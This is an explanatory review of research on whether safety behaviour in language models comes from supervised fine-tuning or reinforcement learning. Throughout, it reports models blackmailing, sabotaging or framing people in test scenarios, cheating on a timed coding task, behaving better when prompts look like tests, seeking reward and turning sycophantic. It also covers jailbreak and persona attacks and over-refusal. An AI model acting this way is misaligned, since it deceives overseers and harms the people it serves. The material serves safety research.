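The average of 9.1 points needs some care. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use real traffic from OpenAI's products, which Jagadeesh and colleagues included partly to check that the model hadn't simply learned to recognize tests. On those, the trained model was better on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The average over the other 37 must then be

$$\frac{53\times 9.1 - 16\times 3.6}{37} \approx 11.5$$

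The gain on real traffic was 3.6 points, about a third as large as elsewhere. Real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may behave especially well when a prompt looks like a test. Either way, the gain on real traffic is the better guide to what ordinary users would notice.

The 53 evaluations are also not 53 independent pieces of evidence. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 33 alignment evaluations across 13 OpenAI models and found an average correlation of 0.107 between them. That sounds tiny, but it adds up over many tests. If the gains on the 53 evaluations were correlated to the same degree, they would carry about as much information as

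$$\frac{53}{1+52\times 0.107}\approx 8$$

independent ones. This is only a rough guide, since correlations between models' scores needn't match correlations between gains. Eight independent tests that mostly point the same way would still be good evidence. They would just be less overwhelming than 44 wins out of 53.

The trained model also scored higher on general ability, which is a little suspicious. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. Careful habits may help with programming, or this run may have turned out better than the baseline for reasons unrelated to the traits. The study's error bars can't rule out the second explanation, because they reflect variation between sampled answers and not between repeated training runs. Still, luck is a poor explanation for the whole effect, because all three runs with rewards for good behaviour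 beat the baseline and the run with a generic reward did not. The trained model also refused more often, but this doesn't account for most of the improvement.

### Resistance to personas and to harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tried to push the models into bad behaviour by putting a persona prompt before each conversation, such as one that steers the model towards inaccurate and overconfident medical advice. They measured the models' average score on five health and mental-health evaluations.

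| Prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Persona for disallowed mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trait-trained model's by 26%. The helpful persona raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model still responded to instructions. A developer would want this selective resistance, and both models in this comparison had the same amount of RL.

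Still, these attacks were mild, because nobody revised the personas after seeing how the trained model replied. The tests also covered only health and mental health, and the training data included health conversations. The result is good evidence that trait training protects a model against some hostile instructions in a familiar domain, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against a determined attacker.

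In the last test, on harmful fine-tuning, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice and recorded how far each one's scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before any RL | Model after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

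On HealthBench, which measures the quality of medical answers, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts. Outside health, the RL-trained model was damaged much less. It seems to have picked up much of the bad medical advice without becoming a worse model in general. Long RL doesn't seem to have simply made the model harder to change, because then its health scores should have held up better too.

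The comparison model had no RL training, whereas the baseline in the other experiments had as much RL as the trained model. In a blog post about the study, the researchers call the result preliminary and say that further work must separate the effect of trait training from that of RL in general. Ordinary RL on mathematics and programming might protect a model just as well. OpenAI could find out by running the same fine-tuning on the standard RL baseline, which it already has.

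### Personas and the missing imitation arm

Jagadeesh and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including helpful and malicious ones. A few steps of SFT, they argue, can draw out one of these personas, but only shallowly. RL on beneficial traits entrenches it, so that it governs behaviour in more situations and is harder to dislodge. If correct, this explanation would be a strong argument for RL.

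The idea is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that training on copied refusals may change little in a model's output beyond the first few tokens. But it is a hypothesis, and the study doesn't test the part about SFT, because it never trained a model by imitation on the trait data. The persona test compares two RL-trained models, and the fine-tuning test compares an RL-trained model with one that had neither RL nor trait training. A gap between "a few steps of SFT" and a long RL run could come from the amount of training rather than the method.

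Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt that imitation has only shallow effects. In the original experiments, training models to copy insecure code changed their behaviour far beyond programming. If copying narrow bad behaviour can change a model's general conduct, copying good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved conduct in new situations, and some of the benefit survived later RL.

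The study is therefore strong evidence that RL can teach behaviour that transfers widely and that the content of the reward matters a great deal, but it is not evidence that imitation would have done worse. OpenAI could test this by using SFT to train another model on the starting model's own highest-scoring answers to the trait conversations, keeping the compute and the other 95% of the data the same. If that model matched the RL version on the 53 evaluations but lost the trained behaviour sooner under hostile personas and harmful fine-tuning, that would support the entrenchment hypothesis. If it kept the behaviour equally well, the criteria used to choose the answers would explain the robustness.

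## Do production models get their safety from RL or from supervised training?

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that Gemini gets most of its safety-relevant behaviour from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from later stages such as RL. The result contradicted the team's expectations. Their short, informal post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, compares finished commercial models with versions whose training stopped after SFT. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because companies seldom release the intermediate versions.

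### Gemini without the later stages

The team ran SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Google's own SFT mixture for Gemini. It then gave these models and the production versions the same tests:

- Harmful requests, to measure unsafe answers, and harmless requests that look harmful, to measure over-refusal.
- Single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool. A grading model judged whether each model made the wrong decision and whether it had realized that it was in a test.
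- ODCV, a benchmark that checks whether an agent breaks rules in order to reach a target.
- A programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script that it couldn't edit. A grader counted the runs in which the model cheated.
- 50,000 random, anonymized user prompts from the free tier of AI Studio, Google's platform for developers. Graders searched the models' reasoning and replies for particular behaviours.

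Google DeepMind charts the scores with 95% confidence intervals and describes the SFT-only and production models as "remarkably similar" across the tests. It therefore plans to try changing Gemini's behaviour at the SFT stage. It also warns against extending the finding to other model families and says later versions of Gemini may differ.

That caution seems wise, because the effects of RL vary between model families. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to detect whether RL makes a model prioritize its grader's approval over doing the task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

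Similar scores don't mean that the Gemini models are safe. The tests measure faults, so the SFT-only models must have cheated on the programming task about as often as the production models. One might have expected more cheating after RL, since a reward for fast code can also reward a trick that makes the code seem faster than it is.

The experiment removes everything after SFT, so it shows that Gemini doesn't need the later stages to reach these scores. RL might still produce the same safety in a model whose SFT data contained no safety examples, but the team did not train such a model. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. A commenter asked how the models behaved before SFT. Without that information, we can't tell whether SFT produced nearly all of the safety or added to a pretrained model that already tended to answer safely.

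### Weak RL or weak tests?

Another commenter suggested that Google's post-training team might be "just bad at safety RL", and cited Sydney, the early Bing chatbot known for its hostile replies, as an example of poor safety training. The commenter believed Sydney had been through some RL, but someone replied that it may have had only SFT, so the example supports neither side. The objection is still fair. An RL stage with few safety prompts or a poor safety reward would leave the scores unchanged whatever RL can do in principle, and OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment raised many safety scores by changing what 5% of an RL run rewarded.

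Commenters also asked what Google DeepMind meant by SFT. The term could cover only training on ordinary collections of example answers, or every training stage that uses the SFT loss. The broader meaning would include training on answers that a model gave under special instructions, as in the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, which may have little to do with copying stock refusals.

The tests may also be too blunt to find a difference. Google DeepMind says that many of the behaviours its graders flagged in the user logs are probably false positives. Suppose a behaviour really occurs in 0.5% of one model's answers and 1% of the other's, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining answers. The measured rates would then be

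$$0.5\% + 0.05\times 99.5\% \approx 5.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\% + 0.05\times 99\% \approx 6.0\%$$

One model misbehaves twice as often as the other, but on a bar chart they look almost the same.

Small tests can also miss a real difference between models. If two models each give unsafe answers to 5% of 400 prompts, their true rates could still differ by about 3 percentage points.

None of the tests in Google DeepMind's post, as described, involves an attacker who reads a model's replies and revises the prompt. Two models can score alike on plain requests and differ greatly under attack. Before Qi and colleagues' recovery training, for instance, Llama 2's chat model already began nearly all its replies to plain harmful requests with a refusal, so such requests could hardly have shown how much the training improved its resistance to prefilling. RL might have made Gemini harder or easier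 to jailbreak without changing any of the scores in the post.

### Why RL can leave a trait alone

If RL reinforces answers that show a trait no more than answers that don't, the trait stays about as common as before.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. People had mostly discussed these pressures in qualitative terms. Apollo Research and its collaborators verified the framework on several RL pipelines.

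Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work on the same problem and derive a short formula. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows a trait, such as refusing. Let $T_t$ be the average of $s$ over the model's answers at training step $t$, and let

$$\omega_t(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

be the factor by which one training step changes an answer's probability. Because $\omega_t$ averages 1 over the model's current answers,

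$$T_{t+1}-T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s]-\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

The change in the trait equals the covariance between the trait and how much training reweights each answer. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. If the trait is measured in the model's internal activity, the equation needs a second term, because training can change how the model represents the same answer.

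Suppose the model refuses to write the defamatory letter 75% of the time, and one update multiplies the probability of each refusal by 1.2 and of each letter by 0.4. Refusals rise from 75% to 90%, so the covariance is 0.15. Now suppose half the refusals and half the letters begin with a formal greeting. Half of all answers begin with a greeting both before and after the update, so the covariance for greetings is zero.

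The covariance is also zero if every answer shows the trait or none does, which may matter for Gemini. If SFT has already made refusals nearly universal, RL has little variation to work with. The covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of refusal is 0.5 when a model refuses half the time but only about 0.1 when it refuses 99% of the time. For the same spread in $\omega_t$, RL could then move the refusal rate at most a fifth as much. RL would barely change the refusal rate because SFT had already taught the model to refuse, not because RL was unable to teach it.

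However, the formula doesn't prove that RL will leave safety unchanged. It holds for any training step, including SFT, and it doesn't predict how training on one kind of prompt will change $\omega_t$ on another. A model uses the same parameters to do mathematics and to respond to harmful requests, so RL on mathematics could change its refusals.

Traits can also spread without being rewarded directly. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a suggested answer that was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Following suggestions had earned them reward, because a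 suggestion that is right half the time is much more accurate than a random guess. The formula's estimates were close to the measured change. The model and task were simple, but the experiment shows how RL for correct answers can make a model more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user).

SFT also affects what RL goes on to strengthen. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* examines how the checkpoint that enters RL shapes the outcome, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A simple case shows how such dynamics can arise. Suppose a model refuses curtly 60% of the time, refuses with a helpful explanation 10% of the time and writes the letter 30% of the time, and RL rewards both kinds of refusal equally. For a plain softmax policy (one that turns a score for each option into a probability), the reward gradient on the score of option $i$ is

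$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the option's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. With rewards of 1 for a refusal and 0 for the letter, this gives +0.18 for curt refusals and +0.03 for explained ones. RL therefore pushes six times as hard on the refusal that SFT had made more common, even though the reward doesn't prefer it.

### Traits inherited from another model

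Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that deleting the training examples that show a bad trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it, and investigates why. Such filtering is the obvious remedy if SFT gives Gemini its bad traits.

It studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and other models lacked. The first was negative emotion when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong. The second was date confusion, in which the model doubted that the year was really 2026 while summarizing documents from that year. The third was blackmail in a contrived scenario that gave the model the opportunity.

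To find where these traits came from, the team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3 and varied only which model wrote the answers. Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the team used Olmo's original answers, which came from two other open models. Answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also moved the student's scores toward the teacher's. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

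The team then looked for small groups of prompts that carried each trait. For date confusion, it found 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it found 540 for which either model's answer involved role-play. It compared four treatments of each group.

| Answers to most prompts | Treatment of the small group | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Replace with Olmo's answers | Absent |
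| Gemini's | Delete the prompts | Present |
| Olmo's | Replace with Gemini's answers | Present |
| Olmo's | Delete the prompts | Absent |

Changing the answers to the prompts had an effect, but deleting the prompts had almost none. Google DeepMind thinks this is because related behaviour in the remaining data makes up for what was deleted. The remaining answers might contain milder versions of the trait that the filter missed, or the model might infer from them what sort of character it is playing and act like that character. It is unclear from the experiments which explanation is right. The date confusion result is also easier to interpret than the blackmail result, because blackmail changed under almost every treatment the team tried. It increased even when Gemini supplied the answers to only 89 safety prompts that one of the two models had refused, less than 1% of the data.

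It is better for developers to replace bad examples than to just delete them. If they remove every conversation in which a model helps with a defamatory letter, the training data may not show how to respond to such a request. Replacing those conversations with good answers to the same request gives the model something to copy.

The follow-up also complicates the original finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a finished model that has been through RL, and SFT on its answers passed some of its traits to another model. Any safety it had gained from RL might transfer in the same way. Google DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to transfer once a teacher model has it, for example through RL. Hou and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where SFT matched RL only when most of the training answers came from a model that had already been through RL.

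If RL-trained models wrote part of Gemini's SFT data, some of the SFT-only versions' safety may still come from RL on an earlier model. Google DeepMind could test this by having two teacher models, one with safety RL and one without, answer the same SFT prompts, then training a student on each set of answers. If the students were equally safe, safety RL would be unnecessary even for the teacher. If the RL-trained teacher's student were safer, a developer might still need safety RL, but could run it on one model and train the next on that model's answers.

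### Explanations and demonstrations

Anthropic has found that the content of the training answers can matter more than whether they show the right action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where a model working with tools could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time on average.

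SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of Claude behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced this rate only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the prompt before training. These answers usually explained why the bad option was wrong, and training on the best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3%.

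An even less similar data set worked better. In it, a user asks for advice about their own ethical dilemma, and the model needs no tools and takes no action. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations brought the rate down to about 1%, which had taken about 85 million tokens of the more similar scenarios. The gain depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave; without that step, the rate was 19%.

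Claude wrote all of these answers, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from the content of the answers and can't be explained by training on its own output. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it let them try many data sets quickly, but they report similar effects, without figures, when they used the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards. If that result holds up, it counts against the algorithm claim, because the training material mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

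Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether gains made before RL survived it. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those then had SFT on carefully written answers. All four then went through RL for harmlessness. The versions with the extra training kept their advantage, and RL improved them further. This was a fairly gentle test, since the RL rewarded the same sort of behaviour as the earlier training. Long RL on programming, where cheating might increase the reward, would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking there.

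Google DeepMind has had similar success with supervised training. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about traits it was meant to have, then on synthetic conversations that displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

Anthropic's account of its earlier models also includes a case where RL-based safety training failed to transfer. Most of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was RLHF data from ordinary chats without tool use. This had been enough for chat assistants, but Kutasov and colleagues now think the lack of tool-use data was largely responsible for Claude 4's blackmail in tests. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the RL environments, the model improved faster on the blackmail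 and sabotage tests, even though the harmful requests were the same and the model never needed the tools.

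## How do the two methods compare on open models?

Anyone can download an open model, train one copy by imitation (SFT) and another by RL, and attack both. In most of the studies that have done this, the RL copy resisted the attacks better, often by a small margin. The choice of SFT data usually made a larger difference than the choice between SFT and RL.

### The same prompts on three models

Jia and colleagues worked with reasoning models, which can be much less safe than chat models of the same size. One of their tests was AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions in seven categories of harm, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. On questions about deception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with the same architecture, scored 0.91.

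Jia and colleagues trained models on STAR-1, a collection of about 1,000 safety prompts with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1. SFT trained the models to imitate these answers, while RL used only the prompts and scored the models' own answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preference data. They also ran SFT on two other collections of safety reasoning, SafeChain and R2D-R1. Their second test, AIR-Bench, measures how often a model refuses requests covering 314 kinds of risk drawn from regulations and company policies.

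| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL had the best score in every column. It beat SFT with STAR-1 data by 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and by 0.07 on AIR-Bench. Changing the SFT data had a much larger effect. On the DeepSeek model, the AttaQ score was 0.37 after SFT with SafeChain data and 0.76 with STAR-1 data, so RL's improvement over SFT looks much larger if the comparison uses SafeChain.

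Unexpectedly, SFT also made Qwen3-8B less likely to refuse requests in a few AIR-Bench categories. One of these was defamation, which would include the request for a letter to an employer.

Only one comparison in the study bears on the penalty claim. With Qwen3-8B, contrastive pivot optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning, scored 0.79 on AttaQ and 0.55 on AIR-Bench, compared with 0.75 and 0.43 for SFT on the same R2D-R1 data. With the DeepSeek model, the gain over SFT was only 0.03 on AttaQ and nothing on AIR-Bench. Training on bad examples without any fresh sampling therefore helped Qwen3-8B a good deal but the DeepSeek model very little.

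RL's lead on AttaQ may partly come from how the benchmark is scored. AttaQ scores answers with an OpenAssistant reward model, and the RL reward came from a Skywork reward model. Both learned from general preferences between answers, and neither applies a written definition of harm. A model trained to score well on one may also score well on the other for reasons unrelated to safety, such as tone. In the RL-trained answer that Jia and colleagues print, the model declines to help a user get back at a classmate and ends with "Kind thoughts and support are available to you."

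The AIR-Bench result is better evidence, because GPT-4o did the judging there and the lead was larger. But AIR-Bench counts refusals, and the study didn't test for over-refusal. Neither benchmark included attacks aimed at the trained models, so we also can't tell from the results which model is harder to jailbreak.

### The Granite result

Jia and colleagues base their main argument against SFT on a third model, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview. SFT on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 and Granite's by 0.02. Granite started out safer, but the DeepSeek model scored higher after SFT.

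They suspected that DeepSeek-R1's text suited a model descended from DeepSeek-R1 but not Granite. To check, they measured how well each model predicted the STAR-1 answers, averaging the negative log-probability over the 60% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The DeepSeek model predicted them better. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that familiarity caused the larger gain, because the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and initial safety.

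RL also improved Granite much less than it improved the DeepSeek model. It beat both the starting model and SFT in most categories, but Jia and colleagues put its average improvement at just over 0.05, compared with 0.41 on the DeepSeek model. SFT lost almost all of its benefit on Granite and RL lost most of its own, so the results don't support the stronger claim that RL transfers between model families while SFT fails to.

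The own-answers claim predicts this pattern. If unfamiliar text is the problem, SFT on Granite's own safe answers should do better than SFT on DeepSeek-R1's. Jia and colleagues could have tested this by having Granite write several answers to each STAR-1 prompt and running SFT on the ones Skywork's model scored highest.

Jia and colleagues also made every version of the DeepSeek model follow the same reasoning and measured the entropy of its predictions at words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark points where reasoning may change direction. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many possible continuations. On AttaQ's unsafe prompts, average entropy was 0.24 before training, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On hard mathematics problems, it was 3.12, 2.73 and 3.00. They conclude that RL suppresses exploration where it is dangerous and preserves it where it is useful.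 But SFT had already produced most of the drop on the unsafe prompts. The methods differ more clearly on mathematics, where RL changed the model less, and that is evidence about forgetting more than about refusals.

### RL with a phrase check

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, asked how little supervision RL needs. Their training prompts came with just one label, harmful or harmless, and no example answers. An instruction told the model to assess the safety of the request first, then answer it or reply with a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The safety reward was

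$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the request is harmful}\\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

$V_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $V_r$ is 1 if the final answer contains one of about twenty stock refusal phrases. The constants $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each reward. For harmless requests, a separate reward model gave a bonus to answers more helpful than their group's average. Nothing scored the safety reasoning itself, so the model could reason in any way that led to the right decision.

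Zhang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of SFT, one in which the model copied plain refusals and another, called SCoT, in which it also copied reasoning about the user's intent. The table gives attack success rates on three of their tests. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting the request. GCG searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, and WildGuardTest is a fixed collection of prompts.

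| Model and training | PAIR | GCG | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original chat model | 67.7% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, copied refusals | 11.5% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, copied reasoning | 8.6% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RL | 4.6% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original chat model | 10.8% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, copied refusals | 7.6% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, copied reasoning | 0.8% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
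| Llama-3.2-3B, RL | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original chat model | 44.4% | 11.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, copied refusals | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, copied reasoning | 0.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

RL did at least as well as SFT in every comparison, and substantially better on the smallest Qwen model. Some of the other gaps are tiny. The PAIR and GCG prompts came from AdvBench, which has 520 harmful instructions, so the 0.6% and 0.8% for Llama under PAIR represent three and four successful attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, each of the three trained models failed on one PAIR prompt, so the model trained on plain copied refusals did as well as the other two.

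The SFT models trained on roughly 10,000 harmful prompts and the RL model on about 3,000, although the RL model wrote eight answers to each. RL's result is more impressive given that it used fewer prompts. However, the comparison is between two training recipes rather than two algorithms alone, since the data and the answers also differed.

The scoring favours RL in one respect. Zhang and colleagues first checked test answers for refusal phrases, using the same check that had supplied the reward, and then used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The phrase check looks for wording such as "I cannot" anywhere in the answer, so a defamatory letter that declares "I cannot stay silent about this man" might count as a refusal. Imitated refusals use the same stock phrases, so the bias is probably small, but scoring every answer with Llama Guard would have removed it.

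The instruction to assess safety first may also account for some of the gain. Giving the original chat model that instruction without further training would be a useful control. It's also unclear how closely the attacks were tailored to each model. Zhang and colleagues call PAIR and GCG adaptive attacks but also describe using them to create two new benchmarks, so they may have generated the prompts once and reused them. If so, the RL model was never tested against attacks that adapted to its responses.

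In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues skipped SFT and applied the safety reward directly to the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B base model. It became safer than Qwen's chat version, which had been through the company's full post-training. The instruction to assess safety seems to have produced enough refusals for RL to reinforce, so a developer can sometimes replace SFT examples with a prompt.

### Stronger supervised baselines

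An RL method can look good because it is compared with weak supervised methods. *SAVeR²* helps address this by running the same tests on several published SFT recipes and several RL algorithms, starting from DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Its own method starts with a short SFT stage on 100 examples, then uses GRPO with four rewards from GPT-4o. These reward reasoning that identifies the danger, output free of harmful content, agreement between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. The plain RL baselines used a single reward for a safe response.

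The paper's headline average combines eight scores. Two depend on whether the written reasoning correctly identifies the risk. The other six measure the safety of the final answer, including under PAIR and under PAP, an attack that uses persuasion. In the table below, "answers only" is the average of those six.

| Method | Training | 7B, all eight | 7B, answers only | 14B, all eight | 14B, answers only |
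|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 | SFT | 87.4 | 96.9 | 87.9 | 94.8 |
| STAR-1 | SFT | 82.8 | 93.8 | 87.2 | 95.8 |
| PPO | RL | 83.5 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.8 |
| GRPO | RL | 78.7 | 94.2 | 82.1 | 94.2 |
| RLOO | RL | 77.6 | 92.3 | 80.3 | 95.0 |
| *SAVeR²* | short SFT, then RL | 92.8 | 97.8 | 94.3 | 99.5 |

At both model sizes, RealSafe-R1, which learned by copying safe reasoning, had a higher headline average than every plain RL run. When only the answers were scored, SFT and plain RL were close, and at 14 billion parameters all five of these models scored between 94.2 and 95.8. If RL by itself produced refusals that transfer much better, the plain RL models should have scored clearly higher here.

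Which method did better also depended on the attack. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, STAR-1 withstood more of the PAIR prompts (98.4%, against 94.6% for GRPO), but GRPO withstood more of the WildJailbreak prompts (99.2%, against 89.6% for STAR-1). Kim and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two kinds of attack.

SFT's higher headline scores come from its models' reasoning. At 14 billion parameters, STAR-1's reasoning correctly identified the risk 57.0% of the time and RealSafe-R1's 63.4%, compared with 12.3% for PPO. The SFT models copied reasoning that named the danger from their training data, while PPO's reward for safe output didn't encourage such reasoning. Yet the PPO model still withstood 99.2% of WildJailbreak's prompts, so a model can evidently refuse these attacks without saying what is wrong with them. When GPT-4o was used to reward good safety reasoning directly, PPO's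 rate of correctly identifying the risk rose to 76.3%.

The full method did best overall, but its training prompts included jailbreaks collected by other projects, so adversarial prompts were not new to it. The scores in the table also come from a version trained without the harmless prompts meant to prevent over-refusal. With those prompts included, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT fell from 99.0 to 96.1, slightly below RealSafe-R1's 97.1, although RealSafe-R1 refuses far more harmless requests.

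Experiments that removed one part of the method at a time suggest that much of the improvement came from what the training rewarded. Removing the reward for harmless output, while keeping the other three, reduced the share of WildJailbreak prompts the model withstood from 98.4% to 66.4%. The method also drops prompts that the model already handles and favours those of moderate difficulty. When the researchers picked prompts at random instead, training did not converge.

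*SAVeR²* also tested the methods of Kim and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, each of which had beaten SFT in the paper that introduced it. On answers alone, Kim and colleagues' method averaged 86.1 at 7 billion parameters, well below STAR-1, and 96.8 at 14 billion, slightly above it. Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 84.9 and 92.0, below STAR-1 at both sizes. They had developed it on chat models, not DeepSeek's reasoning models, so its lower scores may reflect a poor fit with these models more than a weakness in the method. Still, a method's success in the paper that introduces it is weak evidence that it will win on other models.

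A separate test on AdvBench, with GCG, PAIR and a related attack called TAP, gave nearly equal results for imitation and RL. RealSafe-R1 withstood 93.7% of the attacks on average, Kim and colleagues' RL model 92.7% and STAR-1 86.7%. The paper's own model reached 97.3%. The paper also applied its method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and raised the share of safe answers on one benchmark from 94.6% to 98.8%. This shows the method works at a much larger scale, but there was no SFT model of that size to compare it with.

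### Adding RL after imitation

Developers usually run SFT first, so they often have to decide whether a later RL stage is worth adding. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, provide evidence from small models. They used a version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment in which a larger reasoning model, the teacher, received the safety policy and wrote reasoning and answers for a smaller student to copy. They then added GRPO to 12 of the teacher-student pairs.

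The next table shows attack success rates for each student, averaged over the same three teachers before and after GRPO. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people have shared online.

| Student | DAN, SFT | DAN, SFT then GRPO | WildJailbreak, SFT | WildJailbreak, SFT then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% | 17.3% | 25.6% | 18.2% |
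| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.0% | 28.2% | 18.9% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.4% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 27.8% |
| All 12 pairs | 24.2% | 23.9% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

RL made almost no difference on average, with the failure rate on StrongREJECT going from 16.0% to 15.1%. But some teacher-student pairs changed a lot, in both directions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, GRPO cut the larger Qwen student's failures on WildJailbreak from 26.5% to 10.2% and raised the Llama student's from 11.0% to 34.1%. With 2,000 test prompts, these changes are much too big to be sampling error in the test. They could still be due to chance in training, because each pair was trained only once.

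The lack of an average gain is more striking because the scoring should have helped RL. Llama Guard, which judged the tests, also supplied the RL reward, though it filtered the SFT data too. But the RL stage made only one pass over the data and updated a small set of added weights, so a longer run might have done better.

The tables in this paper call for caution because the students' scores on a mathematics test are identical to the decimal before and after GRPO in all 12 pairs, which is probably a copying error. The safety scores do change, but it would be good to confirm them.

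The choice of teacher model to write the SFT answers affected safety far more than adding RL afterward. The Llama student failed on 18.7% of WildJailbreak's prompts before this training, 11.0% after copying the 8-billion-parameter teacher, and 47.3% after copying a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The larger Qwen student failed on 51.1% before and 67.3% after copying QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model. The larger teachers had given safer answers on the training prompts, so choosing the safest teacher would not have prevented these results. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that neither a teacher's size nor its own safety reliably predicts how safe its student will be.

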